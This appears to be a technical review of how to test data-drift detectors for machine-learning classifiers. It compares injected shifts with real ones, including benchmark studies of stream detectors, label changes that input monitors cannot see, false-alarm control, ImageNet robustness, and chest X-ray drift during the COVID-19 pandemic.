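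In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) monitored both the inputs and outputs of classifiers on 21 tabular datasets with ten types of injected shift, including changed class proportions, noise, adversarial changes and biased selection of records. Their most accurate detector overall combined tests on each feature with tests on the classifier's scores. It was only slightly more accurate on average than testing the features alone. Its main benefit was that it missed fewer types of shift, since detectors based on one signal did well on some types and badly on others.

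They also proved that tests on a classifier's scores can lose sensitivity as the classifier becomes less accurate, and they observed this in their experiments. The IBM results on digits agree, since the detector needed more drift with the weaker classifier.

They counted drift as detected only if the p-values of five runs averaged below the limit. If four runs had a p-value of 0.001 and the fifth had 0.3, the average would be 0.061, which is a miss at the 5% level. The IBM rule requires an alarm in half the runs, so the same five runs would count as a detection. Detection rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same drift and number of records.

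### Fourteen detectors on streams of records

The framework of Cerqueira and colleagues, which inserts a change at a random point in shuffled real data, can also be used to compare detectors that receive labels. Their classifier is a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that keeps learning in use. It predicts each record's label, receives the correct label immediately, and then trains on the record. Twelve of the 14 detectors monitor the tree's errors. The other two are ABCD(X), which monitors the input features, and STUDD, which monitors how well a second model imitates the tree.

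They injected four changes:

- **Thinning** drops records of one class with a fixed probability.
- **Label swap** gives all records of one class the label of another.
- **Permutation** puts the features of every record into the same new random order.
- **Filtering** drops records in which a randomly chosen feature is above its median.

The table shows the average F1 scores for abrupt changes, where 1 is a perfect score. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of drifts that the detector finds.

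| Detector | What it monitors | Thinning | Label swap | Permutation | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | Errors | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GMA | Errors | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| STUDD | Imitation of the tree | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| ABCD(X) | Input features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

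ABCD(X) ranked first on abrupt permutation in all seven datasets, but its average rank on thinning and label swap was 13.1 out of 14. A team that tested only permutation would have chosen a detector that found none of the label changes.

Its rank on filtering was also poor, at 12.7. According to the paper's summary, label-free detectors do better on changes to the features, including filtering, than on changes to the labels. This matches the results for STUDD, which ranked 6.4 on abrupt filtering and 4.2 on gradual filtering, but not those for the detector that receives the features themselves.

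The miss is surprising because filtering can change the inputs a lot. If the chosen feature takes many different values, the filter drops half the records, which puts a distance of 0.5 between the feature's old and new distributions. A plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on that column would reach its threshold with about 15 records in each sample, or about 30 with a correction for 60 columns. But if the column is mostly zeros, its median is zero and the filter may drop very few records.

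One possible explanation is how ABCD(X) represents the data. Cerqueira and colleagues ran it with autoencoders and kernel principal component analysis, which learn to compress ordinary records. A record with its features in the wrong order is unlike those the methods learned from, so it should compress badly. The records left after filtering are all ordinary and should compress as well as before. If this guess is right, the detector is better at detecting drift that adds strange records than drift that only removes familiar ones.

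The low scores of the other detectors on thinning and filtering are ambiguous. Both injections leave the remaining records unaltered, and the tree has already trained on similar ones, so its error rate may hardly change. A detector that monitors errors should then raise no alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues count every change in the distribution as drift, so they score the lack of an alarm as a miss. A tester who defines drift by its effect on performance would first measure the tree's accuracy in each trial, and might count some of these misses as correct.

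Detectors also have settings, such as the length of their memory, and a tester who adjusts them on the test data will get inflated results. Cerqueira and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset by trying 30 random combinations on the other six. Most detectors improved, and they attribute much of STEPD's success to this tuning. If an auditor compares a tuned detector with one on its default settings, the difference in results may mainly reflect the tuning.

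Cerqueira and colleagues also repeated the label swap on one dataset with five classifiers and concluded that the ranking of the detectors was largely the same. At least one detector, Page–Hinkley, was a large exception. It scored between 0.00 and 0.06 with four of the classifiers but 0.78 with the fifth, a boosted ensemble, where only one detector did better. A poor result with one classifier is therefore weak evidence against using a detector with another.

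### A new labelling rule for the same inputs

A detector that receives only a fixed classifier's inputs and outputs can't detect a new labelling rule if the inputs stay the same, even with a larger window or a better statistical test.

Most of the injections in the earlier sections can't create this situation. Withheld classes, selection rules, foreign inputs, altered features and transformed images all change the inputs, as do all six IBM methods. The exceptions are the relabelling rule of Shoeibi and colleagues and the weakened causal link of Lafrance and colleagues. An auditor who uses only the IBM methods could therefore see a detector pass every test without learning that it has this blind spot.

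Pullu and colleagues created such a change by adding artificial labels to real data. They used a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows, each describing a collection of products that the shop might recommend. The table had no usable outcome column, so they invented two labelling rules. Rule A labels a row positive if it has any recorded visual similarity to the product that prompted the recommendation (22% of rows), and rule B does so if it has any textual similarity (45%). The two rules disagree on 57% of rows.

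The features stay exactly as they are. Before the drift, every label follows rule A. Afterwards, a chosen share of the rows, φ, can change, and each of these has a positive label with probability

p = p_A + α·σ·(p_B − p_A),

where p_A and p_B are 1 or 0 according to the two rules, σ sets the severity, and α rises from 0 to 1 as the drift takes hold. At full strength, the share of labels that change is σ·φ × 57%. With σ = 0.75 and φ = 0.6, this is about 26% of the labels. In a weaker version, with σ = 0.25 and φ = 0.1, it is 1.4%.

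They divided the table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference sample. A fast version of the kernel test found the strong drift in an average of 80% of the affected buckets and raised false alarms in 3% of the others. It didn't find the weak drift in any bucket.

These results don't contradict the blind spot, because the detectors received the artificial label together with the features. They also don't show that the kernel test detected the new relation between features and labels, because the overlay also changed the share of positive labels, which rises from 22% to about 32% at full strength. A program that only counted positive labels could have raised the same alarm. Pullu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and propose resolving it by running the tests on the features alone, the label alone, both together, and both with the labels shuffled.

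Counting positive labels might have revealed even the weak drift, but the change may have been too close to ordinary variation for a dependable alarm. The weak drift raises the share of positive labels by about 0.57 percentage points, which would be more than four times the standard error if the rows were random samples. The rows were not random, because the reference was the first 100,000 rows of a stored table. Averages also differ by up to 2% between neighbouring buckets, which for the label would be 0.4 points.

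Another experiment in the same paper shows the blind spot more directly, using 20 artificial data streams from five families in which the labelling rule changes but the inputs don't. Tests that compared one feature at a time missed the change in four of the five families. In the fifth, a fault in the program that generated the data gave them something to detect. Kernel tests on the features and label together found the change in all five.

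A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column, including the label, detected the drift in three families and missed it in two. Since the features had not changed, only the label column could have triggered the test. In the two families where it missed the drift, the class proportions probably stayed about the same while the relation between features and labels changed. A monitor that tests each column separately can therefore miss this kind of drift even if it includes the labels.

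*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) studies the same problem in fraud detection, where the true label may arrive months after a transaction. Solozobov trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days of a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions and monitored the next five 30-day windows without labels. The monitors compared the classifier's scores, its uncertainty and 52 input features with the first window. He then injected three changes, each growing stronger from window to window.

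| Injected change | Windows in which the monitors responded |
|---|---|
| Noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in three features, plus changed labels | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

In the last window of the relabelling test, the classifier's F1 score was 0.008, compared with 0.142 without the injection. Every monitor gave exactly the same reading in both cases. This was certain in advance because neither the features nor the classifier had changed, so the experiment illustrates the blind spot but doesn't measure how often it occurs. When Solozobov changed both features and labels, the monitors responded to the noise, but their output could not have shown that the labels had also changed.

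The study has other limits. The classifier was very weak even before the injections, with an F1 score of 0.133. The relabelling also cut the fraud rate from 3.6% in the first monitored window to 0.2% in the last, so it changed the class proportions along with the rule. The two perfect detection rates are also generous, because a window counted as detected if its monitoring score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same window without the injection. A team with a live system has no undisturbed copy of its data to compare with.

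The blind spot disappears if label information reaches the detector, even indirectly. The Hoeffding tree of Cerqueira and colleagues trains on each new label, so after a label swap its answers gradually change even if the inputs don't. A detector that monitors those answers therefore gets some information about the labels, though with a delay. A team with a fixed classifier can instead check a random sample of its answers against true labels. With about 220 labelled records, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a fall in accuracy from a well-established 95% to 90% nine times out of ten.

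### Alarms when nothing has changed

The Trendyol experiment shows why every test needs a control run without drift. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column raised an alarm in every bucket, with or without injected drift. If only the buckets with injected drift had been counted, it would have tied for first among the study's five detectors.

Pullu and colleagues traced the alarms to two columns of identification numbers, one with about 5.9 million different values. The reference rows and the bucket rows came from the start of a stored sequence instead of a random draw, so the two samples contained systematically different identifiers. The distance on these columns was about 0.20 with or without drift, compared with 0.06 on the label that the injection altered. Pullu and colleagues didn't check whether random sampling or dropping the columns would fix the problem, but an auditor can easily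 try both.

Clean data can also supply the alarm threshold. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt split their original data at random 100 times, ran each detector on the two halves, and set its threshold so that only 5% of these comparisons would have caused an alarm. This avoids a problem with the usual Bonferroni correction, which halves the threshold for a two-class classifier because it treats the tests on the two class scores as separate. The scores add up to 1, so the second test repeats the first, and halving the threshold makes real drift harder to find.

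Pullu and colleagues set their kernel test's threshold from 29 clean buckets, which is too few to estimate a low false-alarm rate well. One false alarm in 29 is a rate of 3.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17.2%. The false-alarm rate they reported is probably somewhat too low, because they calculated it partly from the same buckets.

A control made from real data may already contain drift. One Trendyol bucket from before the injection had a test statistic about 20 times the usual value in all eight versions of the experiment. Its product collections were 19% larger than average, and its similarity scores were more than 10% lower. The detector had found a real difference, but the scoring counted it as a false alarm. Shuffling the records, as Cerqueira and colleagues do, prevents this, but the resulting control varies less over time than real traffic.

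Running a test repeatedly also causes false alarms. In 58% of the runs in the IBM sequential experiment, the repeated t-test raised an alarm before any drift. It compared the first of 50 clean samples with each of the other 49, and each comparison could raise a false alarm. If the comparisons had been independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 92% of the runs would have had at least one false alarm.

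Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run instead of at each check. Solozobov reviews one family of them, which works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a tester starts with $1 and may never go into debt. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long they play. The tester can therefore bet after every record and raise an alarm at $20. Solozobov's own monitors use fixed thresholds, and he leaves the sequential version for later work.

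The three sequential methods in the IBM experiment did much better than the repeated t-test, but they still raised false alarms in 0.3% to 15.7% of runs, depending on the method and run length. An auditor should therefore measure the rate for the method and run length being used. A rate per run is hard to interpret without the run's length, because a detector that rarely raises a false alarm in 1,000 records may raise one every week in a busy system.

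In a stream, a detector can look successful just by raising many alarms. GMA had a recall of at least 0.97 on all four injections of Cerqueira and colleagues, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. An alarm counts as correct if it comes within 500 to 2,500 records after an abrupt change, depending on the dataset. This window averages about 5.5% of the stream, so frequent alarms at random times would have a precision of about 5.5% and an F1 score of about 0.10. GMA's scores of 0.10 to 0.15 were hardly better. Comparing every detector with a random one is easy and gives a baseline for judging the best scores on label swap, 0.33 and 0.37.

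A detector may correctly flag a shift that is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new records from old ones, then having people label the records it most confidently classifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. This method needs far fewer labels than labeling the whole window. But it selects the most unusual records, so it roughly estimates accuracy on the injected records, a1, rather than on the whole window.

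### Delay and gradual drift

A detector needs some records from after a change to distinguish the change from chance. Waiting for more records reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. To compare delays between datasets, Cerqueira and colleagues divide the number of records between the onset and the alarm by the longest delay they allow. They calculate this ratio only for drifts that the detector found, so a detector that finds one drift immediately and misses nine has a very short average delay. They therefore advise reading the delay together with the share of drifts detected.

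Gradual drift is harder to detect because the altered records arrive mixed with ordinary ones. If the share of altered records rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 2,500 records, only about 50 of the first 500 are altered, a drift fraction of 10%. After an abrupt change, all 500 would be altered. The number of records needed to detect drift grows with the inverse square of the drift fraction, so detecting drift at 10% takes about 100 times as many records as detecting an abrupt change.

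Detection also depends on the baseline. In successive windows of 500 records, the altered share in this example averages 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If a detector compares each window with a fixed baseline, the difference grows throughout the transition. If it compares each window with the previous one, the difference never exceeds 20 percentage points and disappears after the transition. A classifier that keeps learning may similarly hide the drift, because it adapts during the transition and its error rate never jumps.

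Cerqueira and colleagues gave detectors more time to catch gradual drifts by starting the countdown to the deadline only when the transition was complete. Many detectors still did worse on gradual drifts than on abrupt ones. On permutation, recall fell from 0.96 to 0.76 for ABCD(X), from 0.66 to 0.17 for the error-based detector HDDMA, and from 0.55 to 0.10 for ADWIN. SEED's recall fell less, from 0.93 to 0.87.

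A few detectors seemed to improve. On the same injection, the recall of RDDM, another error-based detector, rose from 0.11 to 0.99. But only 7% of its alarms were correct, so it was mostly just raising more of them, and the longer time limit made it more likely that one would count as a detection.

The Trendyol results show the same tendency on a larger scale. The kernel test detected the strong drift in 20 of 21 affected buckets when it was sudden and in 15 of 21 when it was gradual. Pullu and colleagues ran each version only once, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

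A longer detection delay can lead to fewer extra errors. If an abrupt drift lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points and the alarm comes after 1,500 records, the classifier has made about 150 extra errors. If accuracy falls steadily by the same amount over 2,500 records and the alarm comes only at the end, the average loss is 5 points, or about 125 extra errors. Reporting the extra errors before the alarm, as well as the number of records, gives a fairer comparison between sudden and gradual drift.

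## How injected drift compares with drift observed in real data

Teams that test with injected drift hope the results will also hold for real drift. This depends on whether a classifier that copes with injected changes also copes with real ones, whether the best detector on injected drift is also the best on real drift, and whether real changes resemble the injected ones. The evidence is strongest for the first and weakest for the second.

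### Altered images and new photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on synthetic and natural shifts. The synthetic shifts modify existing images, for example with noise, blur or adversarial changes, while the natural shifts use unmodified images. One natural shift is ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. People are about equally accurate on the old and new photographs, but classifiers do worse on the new ones.

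Among 78 models without any special robustness training, accuracy on the old photographs predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. A model can therefore do well on the new photographs just because it is a better classifier in general. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues calculate

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary accuracy.

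Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the old photographs usually get 70% on the new ones. A model with the same accuracy on the old photographs that gets 73% on the new ones has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness to the new photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 for adversarial changes. Robustness to some individual changes, such as brightness and blur, was a better predictor than average robustness over all corruptions, but training models on brightness changes or blur did not make them much more robust to the new photographs.

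The correlations may be low partly because there was little variation in robustness to predict. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness Taori and colleagues list for this kind of shift is 2.1 points. If nearly all models are about equally robust to a natural shift, no synthetic test can rank them well.

Training on synthetic changes helped more with another natural shift. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and found that training on heavily altered images improved accuracy on it. Taori and colleagues confirmed this, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for a model trained with two such methods and 22.7 points for one trained on adversarial examples. A plausible reason is that renditions differ from photographs mainly in texture and style, which these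 training methods also vary, whereas the ImageNetV2 photographs don't differ from the original ones in such an obvious way. Whether robustness carries over therefore depends on both the synthetic change and the natural shift.

A real gain in robustness may not make a model the better choice. Taori and colleagues also tested models on neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people, scoring each model on the frame it handled worst. On one of the two video datasets, models trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were that much more accurate on these frames than their accuracy without the drift would predict. But the ResNet-50 versions were still 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the same network with ordinary training. An auditor who reports only the loss under drift would therefore recommend the less accurate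 model.

All these models date from 2020 or earlier. *LAION-C* found that models pretrained on web images may have been trained on many common corruptions, so the correlation of 0.24 may not apply to them.

### New cameras, regions and hospitals

More recently, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on five datasets with controlled shifts and three with real ones in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They created the controlled shifts by selecting training images according to attributes such as colour, lighting or hairstyle. The real datasets contain wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from other years and regions, and tissue images from other hospitals.

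The table shows the effect of adding image augmentation (randomly altering the training images). The first row gives results for ResNet-18, a small network, and the second gives the same network's results averaged over four kinds of augmentation.

| | Controlled shifts, no pretraining | Real shifts, no pretraining | Controlled shifts, pretrained | Real shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 53.9% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
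| With augmentation | 69.8% | 51.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% |

Jeon and colleagues found that augmentation helped pretrained networks on both controlled and real shifts. Without pretraining, it raised accuracy by 7.4 points on the controlled shifts but lowered it by 2.7 on the real ones, so a team that adopted augmentation because of the controlled test would have made its classifier slightly worse on real data. Their conclusion that the controlled and real results agree therefore holds only for the pretrained networks.

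Across all 17 training methods based on ResNet-18, including the plain network, the rank correlation between the published averages for controlled and real accuracy is 0.66 with pretraining and only 0.20 without it. With only 17 methods, much of this difference could be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.66 is high enough that controlled tests can probably help a team choose between training methods, at least for pretrained networks.

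Models' accuracy carries over from injected to real drift much less well than their ranking does. Seven large vision–language models, used without further training, averaged 82% on the controlled datasets and 32% on the real ones. The shift explains only part of this gap, because the controlled tasks have at most five classes, while the wildlife and satellite tasks have many more. Some of the models may also be poor at classifying tissue images, even without a shift. Both versions of CLIP scored 50% on the two-class tumour task, the score expected from guessing, and would probably have scored the same on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

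### Several changes at once

The real datasets combine changes that injection experiments usually study separately. In the wildlife photographs, the cameras are new and some species are much rarer than others. Such mixtures seem to be common. Wang and colleagues found that the rule linking inputs to labels had changed in many of their pairs of real populations, often along with the inputs.

Jeon and colleagues studied mixtures of three controlled shifts. In the first, an attribute such as background colour was closely correlated with the class in the training data but not in the test data. In the second, some values of an attribute were rare in the training data, which corresponds to thinning. In the third, some values were absent from the training data, which corresponds to exclusion.

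Combining more shifts generally lowered accuracy further, except when one of them was the misleading correlation. That shift did more harm than thinning and exclusion together, and adding either of them to it made almost no difference. A classifier that already relies on the background instead of the object has little accuracy left to lose when some colours are also rare. This comparison rests mainly on two datasets, one of simple drawn shapes and one of celebrity photographs.

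Adding up the losses from single injections can overestimate or underestimate the loss when the changes occur together. If a misleading background lowers accuracy by 20 points and rare colours lower it by 5, the two together may lower it by barely more than 20. The sum can be too low when either of two features is enough for the classifier to recognise an object. For example, a classifier that can recognise a delivery van by its shape or its logo loses no accuracy when only one is hidden, but it fails when fog obscures the shape and the logo is covered. If a team expects two changes to occur together, the auditor should inject each one alone and then both together.

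A combination of drift types may be harder for the classifier but easier to detect. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the detector based on class scores found medium image changes in 67% of trials with 100 images, and in 93% when the testers also removed images of one class. The comparison is imperfect because the 93% comes from tests that altered half of the images, while the 67% is an average over tests that altered 10%, 50% and 100% of them.

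Injecting real records often changes several things at once, even when the tester intends to change only one. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, planted drift in chest X-rays by adding images of patients from a chosen group. Adding patients with pneumonia, for example, also adds patients with lung opacity, a common sign of pneumonia. Kore and colleagues therefore recorded every other category whose share rose by more than five percentage points. Without this record, an auditor may attribute an alarm to the wrong change.

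### Planted drift and the pandemic

Kore and colleagues also had an example of real drift in their data. Their 239,235 X-rays came from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, from 2016 to 2020, including the first wave of COVID-19. Their classifier was built to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They tested three drift detectors, all using a kernel test. One compared compressed versions of the images, one compared the classifier's outputs, and one combined the two.

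The injected-drift test compared 4,000 ordinary images with 4,000 that included a growing share from one patient group. The table shows the injected share at which the combined detector found a significant difference. If a group already makes up a share s of the patients and the tester injects a share δ, the group's total share rises by δ(1 − s), as shown in the last column.

| Injected group | Usual share of patients | Injected share needed | Rise in the group's total share |
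|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 4.7 points |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 12.9 points |
| Aged 65 or over | 62% | 30% | 11.4 points |

Young patients look six times as easy to detect as old ones when the size of the injection is measured by the injected share, but only about 2.4 times as easy when it is measured by the rise in total share. Part of the apparent difference between groups therefore comes from the choice of measure. That choice doesn't explain all of the difference, because the detectors also found inpatients more easily than outpatients, who make up only 19% of the patients.

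To look for drift during the pandemic, Kore and colleagues compared periods of about 30 days, with a 30-day gap between them, using 500 images from each. The combined detector raised one alarm after the first wave began and another after it ended, both with a delay. The second alarm is expected, because the detector compares each period with a recent one and the return to normal is also a change.

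Kore and colleagues' detector needed only 500 images to detect the pandemic, a result their injection tests would not have suggested. When they injected male patients, the detector raised an alarm with 4,000 images only once the injected share reached 40%, and with 500 images it never came close to raising one. The pandemic probably changed the images much more than the increase in men did, because it brought in a lung pattern that had been uncommon and public health rules kept many other patients away. A detection threshold from one injection applies only to real changes that affect the detector's signal about as strongly.

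The study can't show whether the detectors would rank the same way on real drift, because Kore and colleagues report the pandemic result only for the combined detector. On planted drift, this detector was usually the most sensitive, and the one based on outputs alone was nearly as good. Even if they had run all three on the pandemic data, one event would give each detector only one success or failure. A useful comparison needs many events with known dates, such as equipment changes at many hospitals, and the same detectors tested on planted drift beforehand.

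A single ranking of detectors based on injected drift may not hold for all real drift. In the experiments of Cerqueira and colleagues, the best detector depended on the type of drift injected, so it would presumably also depend on the type of real drift. A team can hope at most for a ranking that holds for real drift similar to the drift it injected.

### Detected shifts that do no harm

The X-ray classifier's average AUROC stayed about the same throughout the first wave. Kore and colleagues use this to argue that teams should monitor the inputs as well as performance. By the definition of drift used here, however, the alarm correctly detected a harmless shift.

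That conclusion depends on how well AUROC measures harm. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the classifier could miss every case without affecting its score. The labels also came from software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote those reports. Average scores can also hide losses on individual findings. In one test that injected drift by changing the mix of the two hospital sites, average scores changed by less than three percentage points, while scores for some individual findings changed more.

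Kore and colleagues describe another way a team can miss a drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women because its patients were once 90% men. The error rate in this sample is 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses to 90% women, the error rate among actual patients rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. With an alarm for changes in the inputs, the hospital would know to choose a new sample.

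Other shifts are more clearly harmless. Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They left the photographs unaltered but chose where to divide them, using angles from 0 to 175 degrees for the reference images and from 180 to 355 degrees for the test images. Their detectors identified the difference, and correctly raised no alarm when the researchers mixed all the angles at random. However, the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

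Rabanser and colleagues found an unintended shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers have long treated as random samples from the same source. The main cause was the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training set and is more open and centred in the test set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected significance threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Rabanser and colleagues judged the shift harmless after checking the classifier on the most unusual images.

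In injection experiments on MNIST, if a tester uses the training images as the baseline and the test images as ordinary records, the detector may raise an alarm before any injection. Mixing the two sets and splitting them again at random removes the difference between them. The tester can check the split by running the detector without injected records.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show how a classifier can be completely unaffected by a change that a detector finds easily. The last layer of many neural networks calculates its outputs as

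z = Wh + b,

where h is a list of numbers that represents the image inside the network, and W and b are fixed. If δ is a change for which Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the outputs stay the same. Their two chest X-ray classifiers represented each image with 1,024 numbers, and there were 1,013 independent directions in which these could change without affecting any of the 18 outputs.

They made six changes of this kind. A detector that monitored the internal representation raised an alarm for all six, and one that monitored five of the outputs raised none. They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by its squared size, lay in directions that could not affect the five outputs. The representation detector raised an alarm in 97% of the cases and the output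 detector in 52%.

The 52% is consistent with the other alarms being useful and with the output detector missing some harmful changes. Which signal best predicted harm depended on how Badea and colleagues measured harm. For the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, the shift in average probabilities was the best predictor. Its typical error was less than half that of a simple guess based on other kinds of image change. For losses of AUROC, the same signal did worse than the simple guess, and a signal from the internal representation did best. A team therefore has to decide which kind of loss matters before it chooses a detector.

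All these changes were injected, so they show that detection and harm don't always occur together, but not how often this happens in hospitals. The two main classifiers had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the study's own minimum of 0.75. Two other classifiers with AUROCs above 0.75 gave the same result on changes that did not alter the outputs.

### What shuffling removes

Real records that arrive close together are often alike. A lender may receive a burst of similar applications after an advertisement, and a hospital may receive many X-rays of patients with influenza in the same week. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle their data to remove unknown drifts, which also removes these patterns. The IBM loop has the same effect because it draws records at random. Both methods therefore test a detector under easier conditions than it will face in use.

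Dependence between neighbouring records causes false alarms because most tests assume that the records are independent. Suppose the correlation between the confidence scores of neighbouring records is r, and shrinks by the same factor with each further step. When estimating an average, n such records carry about as much information as

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. If r is 0.5, then 1,000 records are worth about 333. A test of averages that should have a false-alarm rate of 5% would have one of about 26%. After shuffling, the same test would have the expected rate, so the tester would not notice the problem. Rabanser and colleagues left the correlation between neighbouring records as an open question for future work.

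Seasonality causes false alarms at predictable times. If loan applications change every December, a detector that compares each month with the previous one may raise an alarm every year. A team can compare December with the previous December instead, but this requires more than a year of data, and the comparison will also include slow changes during that year.

An injection usually simplifies the drift itself as well as the background data. In the framework of Cerqueira and colleagues, each run contains one drift that never reverses, whereas the first wave of the pandemic began and ended within months. Their scoring rules can also count an alarm as correct if it comes shortly before the marked start of a drift, because a real event may produce early signs. Injected drift has none, so they set this allowance to zero. Injection experiments may therefore underestimate a detector that can pick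 up early signs, even though the shuffled background makes its task easier in other ways.

### What injection offers

One advantage of injected drift over real drift is that the tester knows when it began and can measure the detection delay exactly. Kore and colleagues could compare the alarms during the pandemic with daily hospital admissions, but nobody can say which X-ray was the first to show the drift.

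With injected drift, the tester also knows the cause, which is never guaranteed with a real event. The pandemic changed both the diseases and the kinds of patients in the X-rays, so an alarm alone can't show which change triggered it. Badea and colleagues could establish that an alarm was unrelated to the classifier's outputs only because they had made the change themselves.

A tester can repeat an injection with different records, starting points and strengths to get a detection rate and an estimate of its uncertainty. A real event, such as a wave of infections, happens only once. The tester can draw several samples of X-rays from the same month, but they all come from the same wave in the same hospitals, so they show the effect of sampling but not how another wave would look.

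Finally, injection can cover events that have not happened yet. Before COVID-19 appeared, a tester could have withheld one known lung disease from a classifier's training data and used it to stand in for a new one. A lender can test what would happen if a supplier changed the units of a column. Some injected changes are also worth testing even if they rarely occur naturally. Taori and colleagues point out that adversarial examples matter for security because an attacker can produce them on purpose.

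### Replaying past periods

A team with stored production data can complement injection by replaying a past period. They choose a cut-off date, train a stand-in classifier on the records available before it, and give the detector a baseline from the same time. They then run the later records through the classifier and the detector in their original order, releasing each label only when it would have arrived in production. The replay shows when the detector would have raised an alarm and how accurate the stand-in classifier was at that point.

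A tester can replay past data to the deployed classifier only if it did not train on data from that period. A team that retrains every month on all its past data has little left to replay, so the tester needs the stand-in model. Results from that model apply to the deployed classifier only by analogy.

Replay preserves seasonal patterns, the dependence between records and the real mixture of changes. It is particularly useful for measuring false alarms, although quiet periods are often scarce. If a detector raises no alarm in 24 quiet months, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12% a month, with 95% confidence, even if the months are independent. The team also has to judge which months were quiet, and an alarm in a month they judged quiet may reflect a real change. For example, the Trendyol bucket that looked like a false alarm did differ from the others.

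Stored records may also misrepresent the past. A lender has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it rejected, so a replay can't fully test a classifier that would have accepted them. A collection of past failures is even more selective. ImageNet-A, another dataset in the study by Taori and colleagues, consists of real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, but among more accurate models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A team that saves only the records its old classifier got wrong will therefore overestimate how much a new classifier improves accuracy.

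Privacy rules can prevent replay. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft deals with this for an AI assistant in office software with hundreds of millions of users. Developers can't read users' queries or reuse them as tests. Instead, a language model inside the protected system describes each query by 21 properties, such as its purpose, formality and length, and only these descriptions leave the system. Developers measure drift by comparing the distribution of these properties in users' queries with their distribution in the test queries. Every week, they generate new test queries from the users' distribution.

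Levit and colleagues generate queries by linking the properties in a tree and drawing each one according to the value of the property it is linked to. They found that drawing each property separately regularly produced implausible combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone. The generated queries closely match real traffic on the 21 chosen properties, but they don't reproduce the order in which real queries arrived. A change that none of the properties describes would also be missing from both the drift measurement and the new tests.

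A team that can replay its records can also inject drift without shuffling them, by altering or adding records from a chosen date onward. Running the same period without the injection shows which alarms would have occurred anyway. Repeating the test from many starting dates shows whether the detector misses the injected drift at busy times of year, when ordinary variation is greatest. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest keeping the time structure in future versions of their framework, but this would also bring back the unknown drifts that their shuffling removed.
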